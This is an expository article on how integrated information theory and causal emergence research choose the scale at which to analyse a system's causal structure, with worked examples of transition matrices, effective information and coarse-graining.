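# Choosing the Scale of Causal Analysis in Integrated Information Theory and Causal Emergence

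## Why a theory of consciousness must choose a scale

Every description of a physical system has a scale, or grain, which is the size of the units and the length of the time steps it uses. Neuroscientists may describe a small patch of cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as ion channels (pores in a cell's membrane that open and shut to let charged atoms through), as neurons, or as minicolumns (narrow vertical bundles of roughly 100 to 1,000 neurons). The time step can vary too. At 1 millisecond a neuron either fires or stays silent, at 30 milliseconds bursts and pauses become visible, and at 1 second little remains except an average rate of firing. In most of neuroscience, nobody has to decide which of these descriptions is the right one. People who study anaesthetics may look at channels and people who study reading may look at whole regions, and both can be right.

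The freedom to choose a scale is a problem for any theory that identifies consciousness with a system's causal structure. The best known is integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. According to IIT, roughly, a system is conscious to the extent that it constrains its own past and future as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. The strength of those constraints depends on what counts as a part. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who trained with Tononi, gave an example in Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, using two groups of ten neurons. When a neuron in the first group fires, it usually makes one neuron in the second group fire, but which one is close to random. The causal relations between individual neurons are therefore weak, because six active neurons in the first group could lead to any of 210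 patterns of six in the second. But the number of active neurons in the first group is strongly related to the number in the second, because six active neurons in the first group tend to activate six in the second.

The theory would then give two answers about the same piece of brain. If the analyst could choose between them, how conscious a brain is would depend on who was describing it. That is hard to accept, because whether someone has a toothache does not depend on the units another person uses to model their brain. So a theory of this kind needs a rule for choosing the scale, and the rule must depend only on facts about the system.

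### States, interventions and bits

A state is one complete configuration of a system. A single unit that is either off (0) or on (1) has two states, two such units have four, and *n* of them have 2ⁿ. The behaviour of the system goes into a transition probability matrix (TPM), a table with one row for each present state and, along the row, the probability of each next state. For a unit that keeps its state from one step to the next nine times in ten, the TPM is:

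| Present state | Next state 0 | Next state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The numbers in a causal TPM describe what happens after an intervention that sets the unit's state. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(*x*) to distinguish setting *x* from observing it. Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, uses the example of a unit that copies its own state without error. If the unit is at 1, an observer will only ever see 1 follow 1, and cannot tell whether the unit is copying its state or is stuck. Setting it to 0 distinguishes the two cases, because a copying unit stays at 0 and a stuck one returns to 1.

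The current version of IIT starts from a table of this kind. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) assume that the probabilities are known for every state under intervention. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) go further and hold that the TPM of the finest units *is* the physical system, with no mass or charge underlying it. This strong claim makes the choice of scale for the table especially important.

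Scoring a TPM requires two more quantities. One is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, entropy is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another:

*I*(present; next) = *H*(next) − *H*(next | present)

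If an analyst sets the unit in the table to 0 and to 1 equally often, its next state is 0 half the time, so *H*(next) is 1 bit. Knowing the present state leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information between present and next state is 0.53 bits. A perfect copier would have 1 bit, and a unit that flipped a fair coin at each step would have 0. The interventions matter because a perfect copier that was always left at 1 would also have 0, since its state would never vary. Mutual information measured with all present states set equally often, as here, is the system's effective information (EI).

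The same units with the same wiring can have different amounts of EI at different scales. Hoel's doctoral thesis, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016), describes two connected units, each of which fires twice in a row after it receives two spikes in a row. The pair has 0.16 bits of EI over one time step and 1.38 bits over two. Treating each two-step stretch as a single state, burst or no burst, raises EI to 2 bits, the maximum for two on-off units.

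### From the axioms to a definite grain

IIT is unusual in that it starts from experience and reasons to physics. Its axioms are properties that Tononi and colleagues take to be true of every conceivable experience. Its postulates restate the axioms as properties of a substrate, a set of units that one can observe and manipulate. IIT defines physical existence as having causes and effects, so every postulate concerns cause–effect power, the ability to "take and make a difference".

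| | Axiom | Postulate |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Experience exists. | The substrate has cause–effect power. |
| Intrinsicality | Experience exists for itself. | The substrate has this power over itself. |
| Information | Experience is specific: it is this one. | In its present state the substrate picks out one particular cause and one particular effect. |
| Integration | Experience is a whole and does not reduce to separate experiences. | The substrate picks them out as a whole, in a way that does not reduce to separate subsets of units. |
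| Exclusion | Experience is definite: it contains what it contains, neither less nor more. | One definite set of units does this, neither a smaller set nor a larger one. |
| Composition | Experience has structure, made up of distinctions and the relations that bind them. | Subsets of the units have causes and effects of their own, and these can overlap. |

The postulates do not follow logically from the axioms, and IIT's proponents do not claim they do. They call the step from the axioms to the postulates an inference to a good explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* gives the example of epiphenomenalists, who believe that experiences exist and have causes but no effects. Epiphenomenalists can accept the first axiom and reject its postulate without contradicting themselves.

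There is a similar gap between the exclusion axiom and its postulate, and this one bears directly on scale. The axiom is about the borders of an experience. For example, a person looking at a room sees the whole visual field, not just its left half, and does not see the wall behind their head. The axiom doesn't mention neurons or milliseconds, though the encyclopedia's older wording came closer to addressing scale by remarking that consciousness flows at a particular speed. In the postulate, Albantakis and colleagues require that units, updates and states all have a definite grain. They choose that grain by their principle of maximal existence, which holds that when several candidates compete for the same substrate, the one that exists is the one that exists the most.

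"The most" here means the highest system integrated information (φs), IIT's measure of how far a system specifies its own cause and effect as a whole, beyond what its parts do. A set of units with higher φs than every system that overlaps it is a complex, and according to IIT a complex is a substrate of consciousness. The overlapping systems include the same tissue at other grains. Marshall and colleagues give an example with two units, each of which comes on with probability 0.95 if both are on now, and with probability 0.05 or 0.06 otherwise. Treated as two units, in the state where both are off, they have a φs of 0.005. Treated as a single larger unit that is on only when both are on, they have a φs of 0.788. Because the single unit has the higher φs, IIT excludes the two-unit description as a substrate of consciousness, even if it is accurate.

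The rule would have the same effect in the cortex, on a larger scale. *Only what exists can cause*, a 2022 paper on IIT and free will, supposes that the winning units are minicolumns. It argues that neither smaller parts, such as neurons, proteins and atoms, nor larger regions could then also be units of the conscious system, because that would count the same causal power more than once. Marshall and colleagues call the winners the complex's intrinsic units. They suggest that, if these are minicolumns, the time step might be about 30 milliseconds, close to estimates of the interval below which people perceive separate stimuli as simultaneous. They also conclude that a change in spike timing would not affect experience if it left every intrinsic unit in the same state, a consequence that few other theories share.

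This argument depends on inferring from "experience is definite" that "one grain exists and the others do not", an inference that critics contest. But it explains why IIT researchers care so much about the question of scale, which the rest of neuroscience can leave open. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, accept that ion channels, synapses and neurons are all real levels of organisation and useful to experimenters. They deny only that more than one grain exists from the perspective of the conscious system itself.

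### Causal emergence and the reductionist assumption

Work on causal emergence began in the same laboratory. Hoel arrived at the University of Wisconsin in Madison in 2010, and Tononi asked him to explore how information varies with scale. With their colleague Larissa Albantakis, they used EI to compare descriptions of simple networks. Causal emergence occurs when a coarser description scores higher on a measure of causation than the finer description it is built from.

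The case for causal emergence does not depend on IIT's claims about consciousness, so someone can find it persuasive and still think that IIT is false. Hoel's 2026 paper illustrates it with a thermostat. In principle, the positions and speeds of all the particles in a room would let someone predict that the thermostat will read 20°C. The temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of particles was not, since a vast number of others would have produced it too. IIT depends more heavily on causal emergence because, as Marshall and colleagues acknowledge, a search across grains makes sense only if causal power can peak at a coarse one. The two programmes have also come to differ on how many scales matter. Hoel now looks for a whole set of contributing scales, while IIT allows only one.

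They still agree in rejecting the assumption that only the finest level of a system has causal power. The best-known defence of that assumption is the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's causal exclusion argument. A system's micro level fixes everything about its higher levels, a relation philosophers call supervenience. The micro level is also causally complete, meaning that everything that happens has a sufficient cause there. If a higher-level property also caused the same event, the event would have two sufficient causes. It is implausible that this happens every time somebody acts, so Kim concludes that the higher-level property has no causal power of its own. Kim was writing about minds, but the reasoning applies equally to temperatures, cells and markets. *Emergence as the conversion of information* describes a milder version of the view as the "null hypothesis" of reductionism, on which coarse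 descriptions are useful only because they compress the fine ones.

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi agree with Kim that the micro level fixes the higher levels and that causes should not be counted twice. They disagree with him about which level to exclude. They argue that if EI peaks at a coarse scale, avoiding double-counting means excluding the *micro* causes. IIT's proponents reason the same way with φs, although they start, like any reductionist, from the smallest units they can find so that nothing is left out.

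This reply may not answer Kim's exclusion argument, which depends on whether micro causes are sufficient. A higher score at another scale does not make them any less sufficient. The reply treats causal work differently, as the degree to which causes and effects specify each other, and a reductionist can reject that account. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Quanta Magazine that it was hard to find anything in one of Hoel's essays that "the world's most orthodox reductionist would disagree with". Hoel replied that the gain at higher scales is provable. That is true of the score, but the dispute is over whether the score measures causal work in Kim's sense.

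Physicists also object that the noise which coarse descriptions remove is only a name for whatever the model left out. This objection has some force against the example of the ten neurons, but less against deterministic systems in which several different causes lead to the same effect. The 2013 paper by Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi describes such a system, a ring of six logic gates whose EI rises from 2.43 to 3 bits when the gates are grouped into pairs.

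### The line of work and its standing

Tononi proposed IIT in 2004, a year after he and the neuroscientist Olaf Sporns introduced EI. The 2013 paper showed that EI could peak at a coarse scale, and in 2016 the same three researchers and William Marshall extended the result to integrated information in *Can the macro beat the micro?* Both papers used coarse-graining, which ignores the differences between the parts inside a group. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi added black-boxing in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2018), which treats a set of unlike parts as one unit with inputs and an output. IIT reached its present form, IIT 4.0, in 2023, but Marshall, Findlay and colleagues did not publish the full procedure for coarser units until April 2026. Hoel had meanwhile rebuilt the causal emergence programme in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), a preprint that became the journal article of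 January 2026.

In September 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. In 2025, *Nature Neuroscience* published a longer version of the critics' argument, along with a reply from Tononi and colleagues.

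## Writing the finest-grained model and building coarser candidates

A search for the right scale begins with a model at the finest scale, because the analyst calculates every coarser candidate from it. A mistake in this model affects every later score. Work on causal emergence usually takes the model as given. In *Engineering Emergence*, for example, Jansma and Hoel (2025) assume that the finest TPM is well defined and that the analyst knows all its probabilities. IIT is more explicit about the model's requirements, because its proponents intend the answer to hold for real brains.

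### What the micro model must contain

IIT starts from micro units, the finest units that anyone could manipulate and observe. For *n* binary units, the TPM has 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns, so eight units need a table of 65,536 probabilities. Albantakis and colleagues require the table to be complete under intervention, so it needs a row even for states that the system would never enter by itself.

The units must also be independent of one another given the previous state. The probability of a whole next state *u′* is then the product of the probabilities for the separate units:

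*p*(*u′* | *u*) = *p*(*u′*₁ | *u*) × *p*(*u′*₂ | *u*) × … × *p*(*u′*ₙ | *u*)

Suppose that, from some state, each of two units comes on half the time. If they are independent, both come on a quarter of the time. If they instead only ever come on together, either the model leaves out a cause they share, or the time step is long enough for one unit to affect the other within it. Because IIT does not allow instantaneous causes, such a correlation means, under IIT, that the model lacks detail.

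Each micro unit has exactly two states, which Marshall and colleagues call "this way" and "not this way". They argue that a third state would require a mechanism inside the unit to tell it apart from the other two, and a unit with a mechanism inside it is not the finest. They also worry that a unit with a thousand states could hide a great deal of causal power that no way of dividing the system into units would reveal. For this reason, they limit macro units to two states as well.

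The rule is recent. In 2018 Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi required only that a unit have "at least two states", and in 2020 some of the same researchers extended PyPhi, the standard software for IIT, to units with more than two. The argument for the rule is open to question, because it is not obvious why telling three states apart needs an inner mechanism when telling two apart does not. The reply is that, with two states, one is the absence of the other. But that is a logical point and may not hold in nature, since some particles have a spin that gives three possible results when physicists measure it along an axis.

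Most systems of interest are part of something larger. In IIT, the units outside a candidate system are its background units, and the analyst removes their contribution through causal marginalization. To work out effects, the analyst holds the background units in their present state. To work out causes, the analyst needs their previous state, which is usually uncertain. The analyst therefore assigns equal probability to every previous state, updates those probabilities given the present state of all units, inside and outside the system, and uses the results to average over the background units' previous states.

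For example, suppose unit A is on if and only if A and a background unit W were both on one step earlier, and W is on or off with equal probability at each step. A is now off and W is on. On the effect side, W stays fixed at on, so A's next state always matches its current one. On the cause side, A and W cannot both have been on a step ago, because A is off now. That leaves three equally likely previous states of the pair, and W was on in only one of them. Setting A to on a step ago would have left A on now with probability 1/3. When a system has several units, the analyst calculates this probability for each unit separately and multiplies the results, which removes any correlation that comes only from a shared background unit.

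All of this is mechanical once the analyst has a list of units, but the table of probabilities alone does not supply that list. Suppose a system cycles through four states, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1. If the analyst labels the states 00, 01, 11 and 10, the first unit copies the second and the second inverts the first, so each influences the other. If the labels are instead 00, 01, 10 and 11, the second unit flips at every step regardless of the first. IIT gives a pair integrated information only if influence runs in both directions, so under IIT the first pair might be a conscious system and the second could not be.

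Gomez, Mayner and colleagues (2020) met a version of this problem when they wrote the software extension described in *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements*. A 16-state TPM can describe either four two-state units or two four-state units, so the user has to specify which. The two readings have the same EI but typically different integrated information.

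IIT's proponents can answer that the analyst does not choose the labels, because a unit is something one can manipulate on its own. That seems right, but then the physical world must determine what the units are.

### Whether physics supplies such units

*The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (Barrett and Mediano, 2019) makes the best-known objection here. It concerns Φ, the quantity that an earlier version of IIT maximised across scales. Part of the objection was that the theory measured the distance between probability distributions in an arbitrary way. IIT 4.0 no longer uses that distance, so this part mostly no longer applies. The paper's points about continuous quantities and memory also apply to the current theory.

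IIT's calculations give all states equal probability. That is impossible over an unlimited range, and the voltage across a neuron's membrane has no exact upper or lower limit. If an analyst divides the voltage into intervals, as Barrett and Mediano point out, the theory needs a rule for where to divide it and a proof that the score does not keep growing as the intervals get narrower.

A TPM predicts the next state from the present one alone, but many descriptions of real systems have memory, so predicting the next state also requires knowing earlier ones. Barrett and Mediano use a random walk, a quantity that goes up or down by 1 at each step with equal probability. Suppose the analyst records only whether it is above some threshold. If it is just above, it stays above half the time, and if it is any higher, it is certain to stay above for the next step. The probability of going from "above"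 to "above" therefore depends on how likely each height is. If only the two lowest heights above the threshold are possible and they are equally likely, the probability is 0.75. With ten such heights, it is 0.95. If the height has no limit, the heights cannot all be equally likely. As the range grows, the probability approaches 1, which would mean that the walk never crosses the threshold.

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*, renew the objection against IIT 4.0. They argue that the theory gives no answer for a system if any of its possible groupings has memory, and so gives none for brains, whose dynamics have memory at the scales people usually model. They add that nobody has computed the theory's measures on a realistic model of any physical system.

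The claim about memory looks too strong when the micro model is finite and has no memory of its own. Marshall and colleagues calculate the TPM of any grouping by setting the micro units equally often to every sequence of states that fits the group. For such a model, this rule gives every candidate definite probabilities, even where a person watching only the groups would see memory. The objection is more serious at the bottom level, where there is nothing finer to calculate from. The most successful theories in physics, including general relativity and the standard model of particle physics, describe continuous fields that change in continuous time. Space and time may be discrete at extremely small scales, but IIT's proponents do not derive their binary units from any theory of that kind. Barrett and Mediano would prefer to rewrite IIT for fields, and they note that this would remove the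 need to choose a grain.

Quantum mechanics does offer some discrete units, such as the qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, which gives one of two results when measured. In *Computing the Integrated Information of a Quantum Mechanism*, Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023) extended part of IIT to small sets of qubits. They had to revise the independence requirement because the joint state of entangled qubits can't be broken down into a separate state for each qubit. In one example, a two-qubit gate produces an entangled pair that specifies 2 ibits (IIT's unit of intrinsic information) about its cause, while neither qubit alone specifies anything.

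This extension is progress, but it does not yet give IIT its bottom level. It covers the integrated information of subsets within a system, but not φs, the measure used to pick the scale. Its results also depend on how the analyst divides the whole quantum state into units, so the labelling problem remains. And it applies to reversible processes, whereas the logic gates in IIT's usual examples are often irreversible. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham leave open how irreversible gates would arise from reversible processes.

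Translating the units a science already uses into binary ones can change a system's integrated information, so it isn't a reliable way to avoid these problems. Gomez and colleagues tested this approach on a model of p53, a protein that suppresses tumours. The model gives p53 three levels of activity and has two other variables with two levels each, which makes 12 states. The standard translation replaces p53 with two binary units and so has 16 states, four of which correspond to nothing in the original. Even if every transition is certain, there are 65,536 ways to fill in the four missing rows of the transition table. Two newer methods fill them in differently, and neither preserves the original amount of integrated information. Some random networks with no integrated information had binary versions with a positive amount, and the reverse also happened. According to IIT, the right translation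 depends on the true binary constituents of p53, which would first have to be found.

### Three ways of building a larger unit

Once the analyst has a micro model, they can build macro units. Each macro unit needs a set of constituents and a mapping, a rule that turns the constituents' states into a single state, on or off.

Coarse-graining sets the state of the macro unit only by how many of its constituents are on. It is the usual approach in statistical physics and suits constituents that are roughly alike. Black-boxing takes the state of the macro unit from a designated output constituent and ignores the states of the rest. It suits constituents that do different jobs, like the parts of a neuron. The synapses receive signals, the cell body combines them, and the axon hillock (where the outgoing fibre begins) either sends a spike or does not. Averaging over all three would obscure their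 different roles, so the analyst uses the state of the axon hillock as the state of the neuron. The table shows one mapping of each kind for two constituents, A and B.

| A | B | Coarse-graining (on if both are on) | Black-boxing (B is the output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The black-boxing column could not be a coarse-graining, because it treats 01 and 10 differently even though each has one unit on. In the 2018 version, Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi also required the hidden parts of a black box to contribute causally to its output, and did not allow two boxes to share a part. They regarded coarse-graining and black-boxing as the ends of a continuum, with many mixed cases in between.

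Grouping over time applies the same idea to successive states. Here a single unit becomes a macro unit that is on only during a burst of two spikes:

| One step ago | Now | Macro unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of micro steps in the rule, two in this case, is the update grain, written τ. An obvious way to apply the rule is to chop time into blocks of two, but then the result depends on where the first block begins. Marshall and colleagues use a sliding window instead. At every micro step, the macro unit's state depends on the most recent τ steps:

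| Micro step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Burst in the last two steps | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Blocks starting at step 1 would give 0, 1, 0, and blocks starting at step 2 would give 1, 0. The window requires no choice of starting point. The macro unit can change state at any micro step, although its TPM still relates one full window to the next full window.

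The constituents of a macro unit can themselves be groups, which Marshall and colleagues call meso units. If a meso unit covers four micro steps and a macro unit covers two meso steps, the macro unit has an update grain of eight micro steps. Marshall and colleagues suspect that large systems need such intermediate levels to form unified wholes, and they point out that these levels are common in biology.

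### Calculating the candidate's own table

A macro unit needs probabilities as well as a definition. Marshall and colleagues argue that deriving them by simply running the micro model forward and translating the result can count the same causal power twice. Suppose that one macro unit, P, affects another, R, only through some micro units inside a third, Q. Those micro units already contribute causal power as parts of Q. If they also carried P's influence to R, they would have a second role that does not appear at the macro scale. Their procedure therefore replaces such indirect routes with noise.

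Background units raise a similar problem when a macro step lasts several micro steps, because they then have time to pass influence along. IIT lets each background unit do this for at most one macro unit, and chooses the assignment that gives the whole system the highest φs. After cutting the forbidden routes, the analyst calculates the probability of each sequence of τ micro states, marginalizes the background, and then translates the sequences into macro states. Because the analyst marginalizes the background after calculating the sequence probabilities, background units start in their actual state but can change during the macro step.

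The two-unit example from the previous section shows the final translation. Each unit comes on with probability 0.95 if both are on now, and with probability 0.05 or 0.06 otherwise, and the macro unit is on only when both are. If the macro unit is on now, it stays on with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. If it is off, the pair could be in state 00, 01 or 10. Both units come on next with probability 0.0025 from 00 and 0.003 from either 01 or 10. The analyst weights the three states equally and gets a probability of 0.0028 that the macro unit turns on.

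| Macro unit now | Next off | Next on |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.9972 | 0.0028 |
| On | 0.0975 | 0.9025 |

The procedure assigns equal weights regardless of how the system behaves. Without intervention, this pair spends far more time in 00 than in 01 or 10. The weights hardly matter here, because the three probabilities being weighted are so close together.

### Counting the candidates

Even very small systems have many coarser descriptions. Jansma and Hoel count the ways to sort a system's states into groups, with each state in exactly one group. Four states allow 15 such partitions, the eight states of three binary units allow 4,140, and the sixteen states of four binary units allow more than ten billion. These totals, known as Bell numbers, grow faster than exponentially with the number of states.

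IIT counts something else, because it builds binary units one at a time. A macro unit with *k* constituents and an update grain of τ has 2^(τ*k*) possible sequences to classify as on or off. That gives 2^(2^(τ*k*)) possible mappings, less the two that would leave the unit always on or always off:

| Constituents (*k*) | Micro steps (τ) | Possible mappings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 254 |
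| 2 | 2 | 65,534 |
| 4 | 1 | 65,534 |
| 4 | 2 | about 10⁷⁷ |

Of the 14 mappings for two constituents over one step, six depend only on how many constituents are on, four copy or invert a single constituent, and four do neither. One of the last four gives "on" only when A is on and B is off. Each grouping appears twice among the 14, once with the names "on" and "off" swapped.

IIT and causal emergence search different sets of candidate models. Jansma and Hoel allow the states of A and B to be partitioned into "none on", "one on" and "both on". IIT now excludes this partition because the resulting unit would have three states. But IIT's search includes different lengths of time, while the partitions in *Engineering Emergence* group states at a single moment.

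Meso units make IIT's search smaller. There are 65,534 ways to map four micro units directly to one macro unit. If the micro units are first grouped into two pairs, there are 14 mappings for each pair and 14 for the top level, or at most 2,744 combinations. The analyst starts with each micro unit as a possible unit, forms systems from these units, and treats the systems that qualify as new possible units, repeating the process until nothing new appears. To qualify, a group must have higher φs than anything built from its own constituents, a condition IIT calls "maximally irreducible within".

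### Dynamical consistency

One can predict a system's future macro state by running the micro model and then grouping the result, or by grouping first and then running the macro model. A grouping is dynamically consistent if the two predictions always agree. This requires all micro states in a group to have the same probability of moving into any given other group.

Whether a macro model of the four-state cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1 matches the micro model depends on how the states are grouped. Grouping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 gives two macro states that always alternate, as they do in the micro model. If 1 is grouped with 2 and 3 with 4, state 1 moves to 2 and stays in the first group, while state 2 moves to 3 and leaves it. With the states in each group weighted equally, the macro model gives a 50% chance of switching groups at each step. It therefore predicts a 50% chance that a system now in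 the first group will be there two steps later. In the micro model the chance is zero, because after two steps 1 leads to 3 and 2 leads to 4, both in the second group.

Several research programmes aim for agreement of this kind. Marshall and colleagues mention work that compresses a system while preserving its micro dynamics, including a 2020 paper by Brennan Klein and Hoel. They also mention work that looks for closed levels, which can be described without reference to anything below them, and cite an information closure theory of consciousness (2020) as an example. IIT does not require such agreement of a candidate. Marshall and colleagues attribute this difference to purpose, since those programmes are meant to produce good predictions or compact descriptions, while IIT is meant to identify what has causal power from the system's own perspective.

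This is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves IIT open to an objection. A consistent grouping has the same TPM however one weights the micro states inside each group, so the system alone determines it, whereas the TPM of an inconsistent grouping depends partly on the weights. IIT always uses equal weights, and its proponents can say that any others would bring in an observer's information. A critic could still fairly ask whether a high score for an inconsistent grouping reflects the system or the weighting.

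### How this stage goes wrong

The most common fault in practice is choosing a micro level for convenience. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a working causal model will be neither complete nor made of the smallest units. If an analyst starts with neurons, synapses and ion channels are never tested, so finding that neurons or something coarser scored highest doesn't show how those smaller units would compare. The choice can also break the model's requirements. Gomez and colleagues simulated three neurons in steps of 10 milliseconds, with each neuron unable to fire in the step after a spike. At that time step, the present state is enough to tell which neurons can fire. At 1 millisecond, the same recovery period would last many steps, so the present state would no longer show whether a silent neuron was ready to fire. The way spikes were recorded also affected the score. The simulated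 neurons sometimes fired twice in a step, and counting spikes (none, one or two) gave less integrated information than recording only whether a neuron had fired.

Another fault is gerrymandering, or drawing the borders of a group to suit the result. Jansma and Hoel consider grouping parts of a computer at random. Most groups would mix pieces of different transistors, and their TPMs would be noise. Such groups do little harm as long as their score is low. It is worse when parts that do not interact at all look like a unit because an analyst has defined them as one. In earlier versions of IIT, analysts tested only whether the whole system was integrated, and they kept such groups in check by cutting through macro units at the micro level. Marshall and colleagues now think this contradicted the idea that the system exists as a set of macro units, so they test each unit directly. When the TPM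 comes from limited data, a search through 65,534 mappings will also find some that look orderly by chance.

Even plentiful observed data are a poor substitute for interventions. A recording has no row for a state the system never entered, so the analyst has to guess, as with the missing rows in the p53 model. Barrett and Mediano, though critics of IIT, describe a further problem with weighting states by how often they occurred. The system's statistics might change the moment a recording stops, so nobody can be sure of having seen everything the system could do. They conclude that giving every state equal odds is the only choice that does not depend on what an observer happens to know. Many practical variants of Φ use observed frequencies anyway. These variants can handle continuous quantities and memory, as long as the statistics stay stable over time, but they behave very differently from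 one another even on small networks.

Observed frequencies can safely be used after the causal analysis is finished. To report Φ for whole recording sessions, *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* first calculates Φ for every state from the TPM, then averages the values, weighted by how often each state occurred. This weighting does not change Φ for any single state.

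## Scoring scales by effective information

An analyst who has a TPM for the finest model and another for each coarser candidate still needs a way to rank them. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi proposed one in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013). They calculate the effective information (EI) of every candidate and look for the highest. Causal emergence is then a difference in bits:

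causal emergence = EI(macro) − EI(micro)

If the difference is negative for every coarser candidate, the micro model wins, and they call the result causal reduction.

To measure EI, the analyst sets the system to each of its *n* states with probability 1/*n* and looks at which states follow. Averaging the rows of the TPM gives *p̄*, the probability of each next state for someone who doesn't know which state the analyst set. A state makes a difference to the future to the extent that its own row differs from this average. The 2013 paper measures that difference in bits, as the state's effect information:

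effect information of *s* = Σ *p*(*s′* | *s*) log₂ [*p*(*s′* | *s*) / *p̄*(*s′*)]

EI is the average effect information over all *n* states, which works out to *H*(next) − *H*(next | present).

*A primer on causal emergence* (Hoel, 2021) gives the example of a faulty light bulb. With the switch up, the bulb lights 80% of the time, and with the switch down it never does. If the analyst sets the switch up and down equally often, the bulb is on 40% of the time. "Up" then has 0.48 bits of effect information and "down" has 0.74, so the EI, their average, is 0.61 bits.

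### Determinism, degeneracy and the number of states

A system can lose EI because one state leads to several possible next states, or because several states lead to the same one. Determinism and degeneracy measure these on a scale from 0 to 1:

determinism = 1 − *H*(next | present) / log₂ *n*

degeneracy = 1 − *H*(next) / log₂ *n*

The divisor, log₂ *n*, is the highest entropy that *n* states can have. Subtracting degeneracy from determinism gives the system's effectiveness, and EI is effectiveness multiplied by size:

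EI = log₂ *n* × (determinism − degeneracy)

Four small systems with four states each show how the terms behave:

| Behaviour | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state leads to a different state | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| States 1 and 2 lead at random to 1, 2 or 3; states 3 and 4 lead to 4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Every state leads at random to any of the four | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every state leads to state 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

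The last system is perfectly predictable and still has no EI, because setting its state makes no difference to what happens next.

EI depends on size because a cause with more alternatives can specify more. A reliable light switch has 1 bit of EI. A reliable dial with 256 positions, each producing its own brightness, has 8 bits, although both have an effectiveness of 1. Size therefore favors the micro model, since coarser models always have fewer states. A coarse model can have higher EI than the micro model only if its effectiveness rises by a larger factor than its size, log₂ *n*, falls.

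A coarse model with four states can have at most 2 bits of EI, so it can't score higher than a micro model with more than that. Nor can any coarser model score higher than a micro model that already has an effectiveness of 1, meaning that every state has exactly one cause and one effect. Newtonian mechanics has this property, because the complete present state of a closed system fixes both its past and its future. Hoel leaves open whether the lowest level of physics has it too. If it does, he argues, the method would still help scientists whose finest available model is noisy. That is a sensible defence of EI as a research tool, but causal emergence would then depend on the level of detail at which the analyst's model starts. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the system alone to fix the scale.

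### An example with eight states

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) uses an eight-state system small enough to work through by hand. From any of the first seven states, the system moves to each of those seven with probability 1/7. If it starts in the eighth, it stays there.

If the analyst sets all eight states equally often, each of the first seven comes next with probability 7/8 × 1/7 = 1/8. The eighth also comes next with probability 1/8, so *H*(next) is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Seven of the rows have an entropy of log₂ 7, about 2.81 bits, and the last has none. Therefore:

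EI(micro) = 3 − (7/8) log₂ 7 ≈ 0.54 bits

The system has no degeneracy, but its determinism is only 0.18. Most of its EI comes from the eighth state, which has 3 bits of effect information. Each of the others has 0.19 bits, because setting the system to one of them rules out only the eighth as the next state.

Now suppose the analyst groups the first seven states into a macro state A and calls the eighth B. Setting the system to A means setting it to one of the seven micro states, chosen with equal probability. A always leads to A and B always leads to B. With A and B set equally often, *H*(next) is 1 bit and no uncertainty remains once the present state is known:

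EI(macro) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Size has fallen from 3 bits to 1, but effectiveness has risen from 0.18 to 1. The causal emergence is 0.46 bits.

Most other groupings of these states have lower EI. Putting states 1 to 4 in one group and 5 to 8 in the other reduces EI to about 0.015 bits, well below that of the micro model. Grouping only the first six and leaving the seventh on its own gives 0.92 bits. EI therefore distinguishes good groupings from bad ones, and it gives a higher score to the one most people would choose on looking at the table.

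The two-state model scores higher even when the seven states behave differently. Hoel gives a variant in which each has its own probabilities of moving to the others. The micro model then has 0.81 bits, and the two-state model still has 1. The gap can be much wider. With 999 random states and one fixed state, the micro model would have about 0.01 bits and the two-state model would again have 1.

### Gains in space and time

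The 2013 paper reports gains of this kind in networks of simple units. One network has four units, A to D, each a noisy AND gate (a unit that tends to come on only when both its inputs are on). The micro model has 16 states and 1.15 bits of EI, out of a possible 4. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi grouped A with B and C with D, counting a pair as on only when both its members were on. The resulting four-state model has 1.55 bits. Having fewer states reduced its EI by 0.57 bits, but its greater effectiveness added 0.97 bits. About 91% of those 0.97 bits came from determinism, which rose from 0.34 to 0.78.

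EI can be higher at a coarser scale even in a system without noise. In the ring of six gates whose EI rises from 2.43 to 3 bits, determinism is 1 at both scales. The whole gain comes from the drop in degeneracy from 0.59 to 0 when the gates are grouped into pairs.

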